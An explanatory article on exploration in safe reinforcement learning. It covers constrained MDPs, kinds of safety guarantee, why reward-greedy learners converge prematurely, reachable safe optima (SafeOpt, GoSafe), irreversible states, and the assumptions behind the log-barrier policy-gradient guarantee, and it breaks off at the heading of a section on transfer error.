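# Exploration in safe reinforcement learning and the risk of settling on a suboptimal policy

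## Learning a policy under a safety limit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning limits the harm the agent may do, and in its strictest form those limits hold even while the agent is learning. The strict form matters for a robot or vehicle that learns in the real world, where a bad trial can mean a collision. However, the agent learns only about behaviour it tries, and it is allowed to try only behaviour it has reason to think is safe. It can therefore converge prematurely, which means settling on behaviour clearly worse than what it could have reached safely.

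### The constrained problem

At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ (for a wheeled robot, its position and speed) and picks an action $a_t$ (a motor command). It receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the environment moves to a next state, partly at random. A policy $\pi$ is the rule for picking actions; if the rule is random, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, and $J_r(\pi)$ is its expected value when the agent follows $\pi$. Many authors let episodes run forever and give later rewards less weight, which changes the formulas slightly but not the ideas.

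A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ to each step. In the robot example that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, use to introduce the idea, the reward is the negative distance to a target and each collision costs 1. With $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of an episode, the task is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

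The number $d$ is the safety budget, and a policy is safe if $J_c(\pi)\le d$. The difference $d-J_c(\pi)$ is the policy's slack. With a budget of 0.2 collisions per episode, a policy that averages 0.15 has a slack of 0.05. Some authors instead use a utility that must stay above a threshold, and flipping the sign turns one form into the other. One could also drop the constraint and subtract collisions from the reward, but then enough reward would offset any number of collisions. *SAFE EXPLORATION VIA POLICY PRIORS* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for keeping the two separate.

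When a safety limit applies only to expected cost, single episodes can exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which the agent can go left as many times as it likes, receiving one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time, before it goes right. Under a limit of $c$ on expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step. For $c=5$ that probability is 5/6, so about one episode in six has no damage and about one in three has more than five units. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers both the expected-cost constraint and stricter ones that cap the cost of every episode, or of every step, with probability 1. One of the stricter constraints is needed if even a single bad episode would be unacceptable.

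### What "safe" can promise

For a given CMDP, a learning algorithm can guarantee safety in three ways: the final policy is safe, the policies deployed during learning are safe on average, or every policy deployed during learning is safe. If the cost budget is 0.2 and the learner deploys four policies in turn, the second guarantee requires their average expected cost to be at most 0.2, while the third requires each policy's expected cost to be at most 0.2.

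| Expected costs of the four policies | Final policy safe? | Average safe? | Every policy safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | yes | no (0.35) | no |
| 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4 | no | yes (0.2) | no |
| 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | yes | yes | yes |

The middle row meets the average limit exactly but uses twice the budget in half the episodes. Over the four policies, the values of $J_c(\pi_k)-d$ are −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, which sum to zero because the negative terms offset the violations. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this error cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. The offset can hide real harm, since driving too carefully in one episode does not repair a car that hit a wall in the episode before. Summing only the positive terms gives a total violation of 0.4.

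The alternating pattern comes from primal-dual methods, a popular family of algorithms that penalize cost, raising the penalty after a violation and lowering it when cost is below the limit. The policy then tends to swing back and forth across the limit. The theoretical guarantees for these methods usually apply to a mixture, a policy drawn at random from all those deployed. In the middle row, that mixture has an expected cost of 0.2 and counts as safe. Müller and colleagues damp the swings and prove that the sum of positive violations grows more slowly than the number of episodes, which keeps violations low in most episodes but does not rule them out.

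Fewer algorithms guarantee that every deployed policy is safe. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, list seven policy gradient algorithms with proven guarantees. Five bound only the average violation, and one guarantees only that the last policy is safe. The seventh, the log-barrier method, keeps every policy safe with high probability by adding a term to the objective that falls toward negative infinity as expected cost approaches the limit. From here on, "safety during learning" means this last guarantee, which is the strongest. It limits only expected cost, so a single episode under a safe policy can still exceed the limit.

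### Following the reward gradient

A policy gradient method describes the policy by a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. It estimates in which direction a small change of $\theta$ would raise the expected return, takes a step that way, and repeats. For an episode of $T$ steps the direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J_r(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;Q_t^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

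where $Q_t^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect from step $t$ onwards if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the change of $\theta$ that makes the action more likely, and $Q$ sets how hard to push. Actions with better consequences get the harder push. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the version for discounted returns.

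The expectation is taken over the states and actions that the current policy produces. In practice, the learner estimates it by running the policy for a number of episodes and averaging. States the policy never enters therefore contribute nothing, and actions it rarely takes appear in few samples. The simplest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. If $p$ is the probability of the better action and a single parameter controls it through the logistic function, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that parameter is $p(1-p)$. This gradient is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but about 250 times smaller at $p=0.001$, even though the difference in reward between the two actions is the same.

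### Exploring on purpose

Exploration means collecting data in order to learn from it, even at some loss of reward. It aims to reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that more data would remove. The randomness of a fair die is not epistemic, since no number of throws makes the next one predictable. An agent can track its epistemic uncertainty by keeping a set of plausible models, meaning every model of the environment that fits the data at a chosen confidence level. Wendl and colleagues describe this set by a best guess $\mu_n$ after $n$ episodes and an error bar around it. A model $\tilde f$ is plausible if $|\tilde f-\mu_n|\le\beta_n\sigma_n$, where $\sigma_n$ is large where data are scarce and $\beta_n$ sets the confidence level.

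Suppose a robot knows a corridor well, with a return of 5 and 0.1 expected collisions, against a budget of 0.2. It has never used a side door. Three plausible models remain for the route behind the door, with returns of 2, 4 and 8 and expected collisions of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. A robot that goes by the average return, about 4.7, stays in the corridor and never finds out. Optimism is planning as if the most favourable plausible model were true. An optimistic robot counts the door as worth 8 and wants to try it. Pessimism judges safety by the least favourable plausible model,

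$$\max_{f\,\text{plausible}} J_c(\pi,f)\le d,$$

and since 0.30 exceeds 0.2, the pessimistic robot must not go through the door yet. It first has to gather data that bear on the door from routes it may already use.

An exploration bonus, also called an intrinsic reward, makes unknown states attractive with less computation. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) gives the common form, in which the agent maximises the sum of $r_t+\lambda r^I_t$, where $r^I_t$ rewards novelty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The bonus may be the error bar $\sigma_n$ or a quantity that shrinks as the agent visits a state more often.

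An exploration bonus does not guarantee that the agent collects the most useful data. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, judge a policy by how well the experience it gathers can substitute for experience gathered under other policies. They construct one simple environment in which the policies that maximise several standard bonuses, including visit counts, prediction error and information gain, do worse on this measure than another policy. They also give conditions under which existing bonuses do work, so the result is a reason to choose a bonus carefully rather than to reject bonuses in general. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent explore through a constraint on epistemic uncertainty instead of a bonus.

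### Counting what learning costs

Two measures of shortfall recur in the theory. Simple regret is the gap in expected return between the best safe policy $\pi^*$ and the policy the learner ends with. Cumulative regret adds up the gap over every policy deployed on the way:

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_n)\big).$$

Wendl and colleagues also require each policy $\pi_n$ to satisfy $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$, so the agent may earn low reward while it learns but must stay within the safety limit.

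Simple regret and cumulative regret can rank learners in opposite order. Suppose the best safe return is 10 per episode. One learner explores for 50 episodes, earning 2 in each, and earns 10 per episode from then on. Another earns 8 from the first episode and never improves. After 100 episodes, the first learner has a simple regret of 0 and a cumulative regret of 400, while the second has 2 and 200. Their cumulative regrets are equal at episode 200, after which the second learner's grows by 2 per episode and the first's stays at 400. A method that converges prematurely can therefore look better in a short trial if it is judged by cumulative regret. A guarantee on simple regret, however, permits any amount of poor performance before the end. Wendl and colleagues raise this objection to ActSafe, the method in *ACTSAFE*, which seeks information first and reward only later.

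### Why a reward-greedy learner may stop early

A reward-greedy learner collects data only with the policy it currently estimates to be best for reward, and its objective gives no bonus for gaining information. Each gradient step changes that policy only slightly, so the data stay close to what the learner already does. According to Wendl and colleagues, safe policy-optimisation methods that scale well often neglect exploration in this way. Such a learner can settle on a suboptimal policy when it could have safely reached a better one. This can happen in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

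When a run of unlucky samples makes a good action rare, the policy seldom samples it again and settles on a worse one. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) produced this failure in *Beyond variance reduction* with two actions worth 1 and 0. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step and takes very large steps when it samples a rare action, and they measured rewards from a baseline of −1. With that baseline, even the action worth 0 counts as a gain, so each use of it makes its next use more likely. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worthless action, with the most failures at the largest step size.

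The baseline was bad, and the plain policy gradient behaves better. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) reports that the plain method with a softmax policy (one that turns scores into probabilities) almost surely reaches the best action where the natural variant can fail. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends convergence in one-state problems to any learning rate. Both results hold in the limit of infinitely many steps. With a limited number of episodes, a gradient of $p(1-p)$ may be little better than none when $p$ is tiny. The distinguishing feature of this failure is that sampling noise causes it, even though the exact gradient would have pointed the right way.

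**The gradient is flat or leads to a local optimum.** In a corridor of 20 pairs of doors, where one wrong choice ends the episode and only the far end holds a reward, a policy that chooses at random reaches the reward about once in a million episodes, so its gradient is almost zero everywhere. If there is also a small reward behind the first wrong door, the gradient leads there. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a similar chain. For policies with a separate probability for each state and action, they prove that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy if the current policy is likely enough to visit the states that an optimal policy visits. Otherwise, the gradient may be small only because the learner has not visited those states. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) also warns that a policy's own randomness may not provide enough exploration to reach an optimum.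 Unlike failures caused by unlucky samples, this one persists even when the learner computes its gradient exactly.

**The better policy is never certified safe.** Suppose the route behind the side door actually causes 0.10 collisions and returns 8, which makes it both safe and better than the corridor. The pessimistic robot still refuses it, because one plausible model predicts 0.30 collisions. The robot will take the route only once data rule out that model, and a learner that keeps to the middle of the corridor may never collect those data. As and colleagues make this objection to log-barrier learners that follow the reward gradient alone. The learner may already know which policy would earn more but lack evidence that it is safe. Optimism about reward doesn't help, since it makes the route more attractive without lowering the worst-case estimate of collisions. CoLSAFE-MDP, the algorithm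 in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), therefore spends its whole first phase learning what is safe and turns to reward afterwards.

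## Choosing the starting policy and the optimum to aim for

### Why the learner needs a safe policy at the start

A learner that guarantees safety during learning must be safe in its first episode, before it has any data. Suppose it can deploy policy A or policy B. One causes 0.1 collisions per episode and the other 0.9, the limit is 0.2, and the learner has no information about which is which. If it always picks the same policy first, it exceeds the limit in one of the two possible environments. If it flips a coin, it exceeds the limit with probability one half. No algorithm can guarantee safety with high probability in this case without outside information that identifies at least one safe policy.

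*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this for reward, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. The paper lists three kinds of assumption that make guarantees possible: every error is recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent can ask for help. Work on CMDPs mostly relies on prior knowledge, usually a policy known to be safe.

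In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), the agent avoids all violations with high probability if it knows a policy with positive slack, meaning one that satisfies the constraints with some margin. If it knows only that such a policy exists, the goal is only to keep the total violation over the whole run bounded, so some deployed policies may be unsafe.

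A starting policy can come from a simulator, offline data or demonstrations. With a simulator, Wendl and colleagues assume a bound on how far the real dynamics can differ from the simulated ones and require the policy to meet the safety limit in every model within that bound. The guarantee no longer holds if the real dynamics fall outside the bound, for example because the floor is more slippery than the bound allows. With offline data, one can learn a model and train a policy in it, penalizing the policy for entering regions with little data. In robotics, the starting policy is often a conventional controller. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, note that engineers typically use a model of the system to obtain an initial controller, which they then tune.

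Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) warn in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* that a policy derived from demonstrations or a teacher may violate the constraints, so someone has to check its safety separately. If 100 independent episodes under one fixed policy contain no collision, the probability of a collision in an episode is below about 3% at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the policy that produced the episodes, not to a neural network trained to imitate it, which may drift into states that the demonstrator never entered.

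### Three different optima

Once the starting policies are fixed, "the best policy" can mean three things: the policy with the highest return, regardless of safety; the best safe policy $\pi^*$, which is the benchmark for regret; or the reachable safe optimum, which is the best policy the learner can reach from its starting policies by steps it can certify as safe.

Suppose a robot must cross a hall with a pillar near the middle. A single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 sets how far to the right it drives, and the direct route is at 0.5. Let the expected return and the expected number of collisions be

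$$J_r(\theta)=10-20\,|\theta-0.5|,\qquad J_c(\theta)=\max\big(0,\;0.35-|\theta-0.45|\big).$$

With a budget of 0.2, the safe values of $\theta$ are 0 to 0.3 (passing on the left) and 0.6 to 1 (passing on the right). The highest return is 10, at $\theta=0.5$, but that route is unsafe. The best safe policy is $\theta=0.6$, with a return of 8. A robot that starts on the left can do no better than $\theta=0.3$, with a return of 6, unless it crosses the gap between the two safe ranges.

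The robot cannot cross the gap if it only deploys policies certified by their closeness to old ones. Such a certificate assumes a limit on how fast the cost can change with $\theta$. If the data at $\theta=0.3$ were enough to certify $\theta=0.6$, they would also certify every value in between, since those values are closer. But the values in between are unsafe, so a valid certificate can't cover $\theta=0.6$. Smaller steps don't help either, because the robot would have to deploy an unsafe policy on the way.

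| Starting policy | Return at the start | Reachable safe optimum | Shortfall against best safe policy | Shortfall against best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta=0.2$ | 4 | 6, at $\theta=0.3$ | 2 | 4 |
| $\theta=0.9$ | 2 | 8, at $\theta=0.6$ | 0 | 2 |

The starting policy with the lower return leads to the better final policy. The table also shows why calling a policy "suboptimal" means little without saying which optimum it is compared with. A learner that starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.3 has a simple regret of 2, but it has not converged prematurely, because it could not have safely reached anything better. A learner that stops at 0.25, with a return of 5, has converged prematurely.

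An agent with a model of the environment can in principle directly certify a policy on the far side of a region of unsafe policies, if its data already cover the situations that policy would meet. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model, but its guarantee covers only safe policies connected to already certified ones by a continuous path of safe policies.

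### How SafeOpt defines what is reachable

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) made the reachable safe optimum a formal target. It introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm designed for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. Doctors cannot try patterns freely, since some may cause pain, but similar patterns tend to have similar effects. SafeOpt therefore starts from a "seed" set of settings known to be safe and works outwards to similar ones.

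SafeOpt assumes that the cost is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of $\theta$, with $L$ known. In the original problem a single function serves as both reward and safety measure and must stay above a threshold. Written for costs, the rule is that data at $\theta$ certify a new value $\theta'$ if

$$u_t(\theta)+L\,|\theta-\theta'|\le d,$$

where $u_t(\theta)$ is an upper confidence bound on the cost at $\theta$. The bound comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error bar at every setting. The left side is the worst cost that $\theta'$ could have.

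Under this rule, the largest step a learner can take is its slack divided by $L$. At $\theta=0.2$ in the hall, the cost is 0.10 and the slack is also 0.10, so a learner that knows the cost exactly and uses $L=2$ can move by 0.10/2, to 0.25. Its next steps reach 0.275 and 0.2875, each halving the remaining distance to 0.3. If the starting policy has no slack, the rule can't certify any other policy. The true value of $L$ is 1, so using $L=2$ only slows the learner, but with $L=0.5$ the rule would allow $\theta=0.4$, where the robot has 0.30 expected collisions.

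Measurements are noisy, so a learner knows costs only to within an error $\varepsilon$. Sui and colleagues define the reachable set by adding $\varepsilon$ to the true cost in the rule above and applying the rule repeatedly until it adds nothing new. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the set reachable from 0.2 ends at 0.28 instead of 0.3, and the best return in it is 5.6. An algorithm that learns costs only to within $\varepsilon$ and extrapolates from them with the Lipschitz bound cannot certify anything beyond that set. Sui and colleagues therefore measure SafeOpt against the optimum inside it.

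SafeOpt chooses each test from two groups of settings in the certified set: those that might be the best, and those where a favourable measurement would certify a new setting. It tests the setting with the widest error bar across both groups. With high probability every test is safe, and after finitely many tests the recommended setting is within $\varepsilon$ of the reachable safe optimum. The bound on the number of tests grows with the number of reachable settings and at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples the bound.

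Later papers kept this benchmark. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) allows several safety constraints separate from the reward and still measures performance against the best result reachable from the initial safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) derives certificates from the Gaussian process without a separate Lipschitz constant, but also aims for the reachable safe optimum. A stronger goal requires a more informative seed set. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt accepts a seed set of any size but may never certify the true safe optimum. Its algorithm avoids this limitation by requiring enough seeds to learn the constraint. For a linear constraint, the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

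Wendl and colleagues note that SafeOpt-type methods suit problems with only a few parameters. These methods also do not use the step-by-step structure of a CMDP. ActSafe later extended the idea of a reachable set to policies in a CMDP.

### Crossing a gap with a backup policy

SafeOpt makes one decision per trial and then waits for the outcome. A robot, however, can stop a trial partway through. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) uses this ability to search beyond the region where the learner starts. Its safety constraint applies to the state at every moment, such as the distance to an obstacle, rather than to an expected total cost.

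GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it can neither enlarge the safe set nor improve the policy. It then varies the starting state too, learns from which states it has a policy that keeps the robot safe, and keeps these policies as backups. After that, it tries parameters that it cannot certify as safe. It monitors the state throughout each trial, and if the robot reaches the edge of the region where it has a backup, it switches to the backup and records the trial as stopped. It may repeat the trial later if that region has grown. If a trial runs to the end without a switch, GoSafe has found a new safe policy, possibly in a safe region disconnected from the first, and it restarts SafeOpt from there.

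Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe finds the best safe policy, to within $\varepsilon$, if that policy never takes the system to the edge of the largest region in which the learner can obtain backups. In the hall, the robot could safely test a route on the right if it already had backups for the places along it. If the best route crosses a place with no backup, GoSafe stops every trial of it early and so never measures how good the route is.

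They tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, where a controller with two parameters to learn must keep a pole upright by rotating the motor-driven arm it is attached to. The SafeOpt stage took 20 trials and stayed in the initial region. GoSafe then spent 100 trials learning backups before it searched globally, and it had to stop most of the global trials early. It eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better reward, and the pole never fell. In two runs, a method that only discourages unsafe trials found a similar optimum after 28 and 18 trials, but with 10 and 7 failures. The test shows that a learner can cross the gap between safe regions without failures, though on this system it took many trials for a small gain. It is weaker evidence for the optimality guarantee, since the researchers cut the search for backups short to save trials.

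### States with no way back

A backup is useful only while the agent can still recover. A crashed helicopter cannot fly home, and a rover that drives into a crater may be unable to climb out. Many exploration methods assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, which would make every mistake reversible.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, drop that assumption and build the possibility of return into their definition of safety. An exploration policy is safe if there is a single return policy that would bring the agent home with at least a chosen probability after an operator recalls it at a random time. This probability is averaged over the agent's beliefs about the environment. The return policy must be a single one because the agent doesn't know which model of the environment is correct.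 If the way back is by the upper path in one plausible model and by the lower path in another, a way back exists in both, but the agent doesn't know which path to take. Using only the average model is not enough, because it can make an unsafe trip look safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets this definition is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for the general problem. They instead use a stricter condition that can be computed efficiently. It uses the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what a move will do, which gives a lower bound on the probability of return. The agent first computes the best return policy under this bound, then the best exploration policy that keeps the bound above the chosen level. Every policy that meets the stricter condition also meets the original definition, but the condition excludes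 some policies that the definition allows, so exploration may be suboptimal. In one of their grid worlds, a move has a 20% chance of leaving no way back, and the method counts that risk double.

Requiring the agent to be able to return can still help it explore. In a simulation on a map of Mars, a rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Its score was the amount of uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps. Without the restriction, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With a required return probability of 0.98 it scored 7,680, and with 0.70 it scored 35,975. The required probability therefore has a large effect on how much the agent learns. Being able to return doesn't guarantee staying within a cost budget, since a rover can be damaged on a trip and still return.

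Prajapat and colleagues combine the two guarantees. Their learner follows a plan only if, under every plausible model, the plan obeys the safety constraints and ends in a known safe set. The learner can replan before reaching that set, so it doesn't have to return there.

### Why guaranteed optimality leads into traps

Moldovan and Abbeel give up some possible performance to keep a way home. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens to an agent that gives up none. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate,

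$$V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's history so far, $V^\pi$ the discounted future reward it can expect, and $V^*$ the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The comparison starts from wherever the agent now is. An agent that has fallen into a trap where every action earns nothing is therefore optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

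The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some course of action, such as driving off a ledge, only ten times, although it could have kept trying indefinitely. A second environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh try, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never makes the eleventh try in the second environment either, and it forever misses a much better policy there. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must try everything infinitely often. If each try carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and it tends to zero as the tries continue. The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation.

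This theorem does not rule out safe learning with a limited goal. It concerns agents that live a single life without resets and must succeed in every computable environment. A learner that assumes a Lipschitz bound excludes environments where driving off a ledge leads to very high reward only on the eleventh try, so it has no reason to test that action. The proof also assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, and that the dangerous option keeps arising with at least some minimum risk.

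An agent can reasonably stop exploring before it is certain. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown time, possibly never, and 1 from then on. An agent that weighs its options by probability tries the second action early. But after a failure at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is about 1%, and another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying it, even though it may be missing a higher reward.

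An agent can also explore with help from a mentor. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act, and prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent's average shortfall against a mentor can shrink to zero even when some errors are irreversible, if knowledge carries over between similar states. Their bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the dimension of the state space. For $n=10$, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. Both guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance rather than that of the best safe policy.

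### What to write down before training

Before the first episode, whoever sets up a safe learner should record the starting policy, its slack, the safety guarantee and the optimum that the learner will be compared with. The record should include the evidence that the starting policy is safe, such as the assumed gap between simulator and reality.

The recorded slack should be the budget minus the upper confidence bound on cost, rather than minus the estimated cost. If the robot at $\theta=0.2$ has an estimated cost of 0.10 ± 0.04, its certified slack is 0.06, and with $L=2$ its first step can be at most 0.03.

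The record should include whether the safety limit applies to expected cost or to every episode, whether the agent must be able to return, and whether the allowed probability of failure covers the whole run. If each policy is allowed a 5% chance of failure, a run of 100 policies could include five unsafe ones on average.

In a small problem like the hall, the engineer may be able to compute all three optima in a simulator. On real hardware they are usually unknown, but the engineer can still record which one the method's guarantee refers to. If it refers to the reachable safe optimum, adding a second starting policy from a different region may help more than a longer run. In the hall, adding a second start at $\theta=0.9$ to the one at $\theta=0.2$ raises the best reachable return from 6 to 8.

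## Reading the optimality guarantee of safe policy gradient

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that LB-SGD, the version of the log-barrier method they analyse, ends close to the best safe policy after roughly $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in return one is willing to accept. The proof assumes that the policy explores well enough. As and colleagues cite that work and warn that this kind of greedy policy search "may result in sub-optimal policies". Their warning is compatible with the proof because it concerns problems where the policy doesn't explore enough.

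### What the theorem promises

LB-SGD climbs the gradient of

$$B_\eta(\theta)=J_r(\pi_\theta)+\eta\,\log\big(d-J_c(\pi_\theta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number, in steps short enough to keep every policy safe. It stops once the estimated gradient has length $\eta/2$ or less. Ni and Kamgarpour let episodes run forever and multiply a reward that comes $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$.

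For one constraint, their main result (Theorem 4.12) says that with high probability every policy in a run of $T$ steps is safe and the final policy satisfies

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_{\text{out}})\le O\!\Big(\tfrac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{\ell\,(1-\gamma)^3}\Big)+O\!\Big(\tfrac{\eta}{\mu_F}\Big)+O\!\Big(\eta\ln\tfrac1\eta\Big)+O\!\big(e^{-C\mu_F T\eta^2}\big)\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_0)\big).$$

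The notation $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors, and $C$ is a constant. The last term, the shortfall of the starting policy $\pi_0$, shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows. A smaller $\eta$ shrinks the two middle terms. The term with the transfer error $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ depends on neither $\eta$ nor $T$, so more data cannot remove it. The constant $\ell$ measures how steeply the learner can always raise its slack when little is left. The Fisher constant $\mu_F$ measures how well the policy explores. It appears twice, because a small value both slows the run and loosens the bound on where the run ends.

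The benchmark $\pi^*$ is the best of all safe policies, which is a harder target than SafeOpt's reachable safe optimum. The guarantee's assumptions therefore have to justify the stronger claim.

### From a small gradient to a small shortfall

A small gradient only shows that no small change of $\theta$ helps much. An earlier analysis of the log-barrier method, on which Ni and Kamgarpour build, would therefore promise only a policy with a small gradient, after about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples. Their Lemma 4.10 turns a small gradient into a small shortfall. For one constraint it reads

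$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_\theta)\le \eta+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{\eta}{d-J_c(\pi_\theta)}\Big)+\frac{G}{\mu_F}\,\big\|\nabla B_\eta(\theta)\big\| .$$

Here $G$ is the greatest length that $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ can have. (The lemma prints $M_h$, which elsewhere in the paper bounds second derivatives, but the proof uses the bound on the gradient.)

The proof relies on the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much more return action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the policy's average choice there. Averaging the advantage over the states and actions that $\pi^*$ visits and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives exactly the difference in return between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_\theta$. The same identity holds for slack. The proof then approximates the advantage by a linear function of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which captures the part that can be gained by changing $\theta$.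 The approximation error produces the $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ term. The rest is the gradient of $B_\eta$ times the inverse of a matrix, and $\mu_F$ limits how large that inverse can be.

The standalone $\eta$ term is the barrier bias, the return that the learner loses by staying away from the safety limit. In the hall with the pillar, a robot on the left has a slack of $0.3-\theta$, and its return rises by 20 per unit of $\theta$, so the barrier gradient is $20-\eta/(0.3-\theta)$. With $\eta=0.01$, the gradient reaches zero at $\theta=0.2995$, where the return is 5.99. The best safe return on that side is 6, so the loss is exactly $\eta$.

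### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a policy's behaviour reacts to a change of its parameters. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the reaction for one action in one state, and the Fisher matrix averages its products over everything the policy visits:

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\!\top}\Big].$$

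Each eigenvalue of $F$ measures how much the behaviour changes when $\theta$ moves slightly in the corresponding direction. If the eigenvalue is tiny, the behaviour hardly changes, so a small gradient in that direction is weak evidence that there is nothing to gain.

Take one state and two actions, with a softmax policy that gives each action a score and chooses the better action with probability $p$. For the better action the vector is $(1-p,\,-(1-p))$, and for the other it is $(-p,\,p)$. Averaging the products gives

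$$F=p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

One eigenvalue is zero, because raising both scores equally does not change the policy. The other is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.02 at $p=0.01$. If there are several states with separate scores, each state's eigenvalues are multiplied by the share of discounted time that the policy spends there. A state's nonzero eigenvalue can therefore be tiny because the policy rarely tries one of the actions or because it rarely reaches the state.

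Ni and Kamgarpour assume relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy, which means that a single $\mu_F>0$ lies below every non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix for every safe $\theta$. The stricter version also forbids zero eigenvalues, which no softmax policy can satisfy. They also show in Fact 4.6 that softmax policies, including those whose scores come from neural networks, violate even the relaxed version as they become deterministic. For plain softmax, the proof shows that if in every state some action has probability at least $1-\kappa$, the eigenvalues sum to at most $4\kappa+4\kappa^2$, which tends to zero with $\kappa$.

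This is awkward because the best policy is often deterministic, for instance when the safety limit does not bind. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest keeping the parameters in a bounded set, so that no action's probability gets too close to 0 or 1. This lowers the return somewhat. For example, if no action can have a probability above 0.99, a policy that must make 20 correct choices in a row succeeds at most 82% of the time.

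Gaussian policies, which add random noise to a continuous action, avoid the problem with determinism if the amount of noise is fixed. But fixed noise does not bring the policy to states it seldom reaches. If such a policy has a separate mean action for each state, the eigenvalue for each state still scales with the share of time spent there.

### The transfer error

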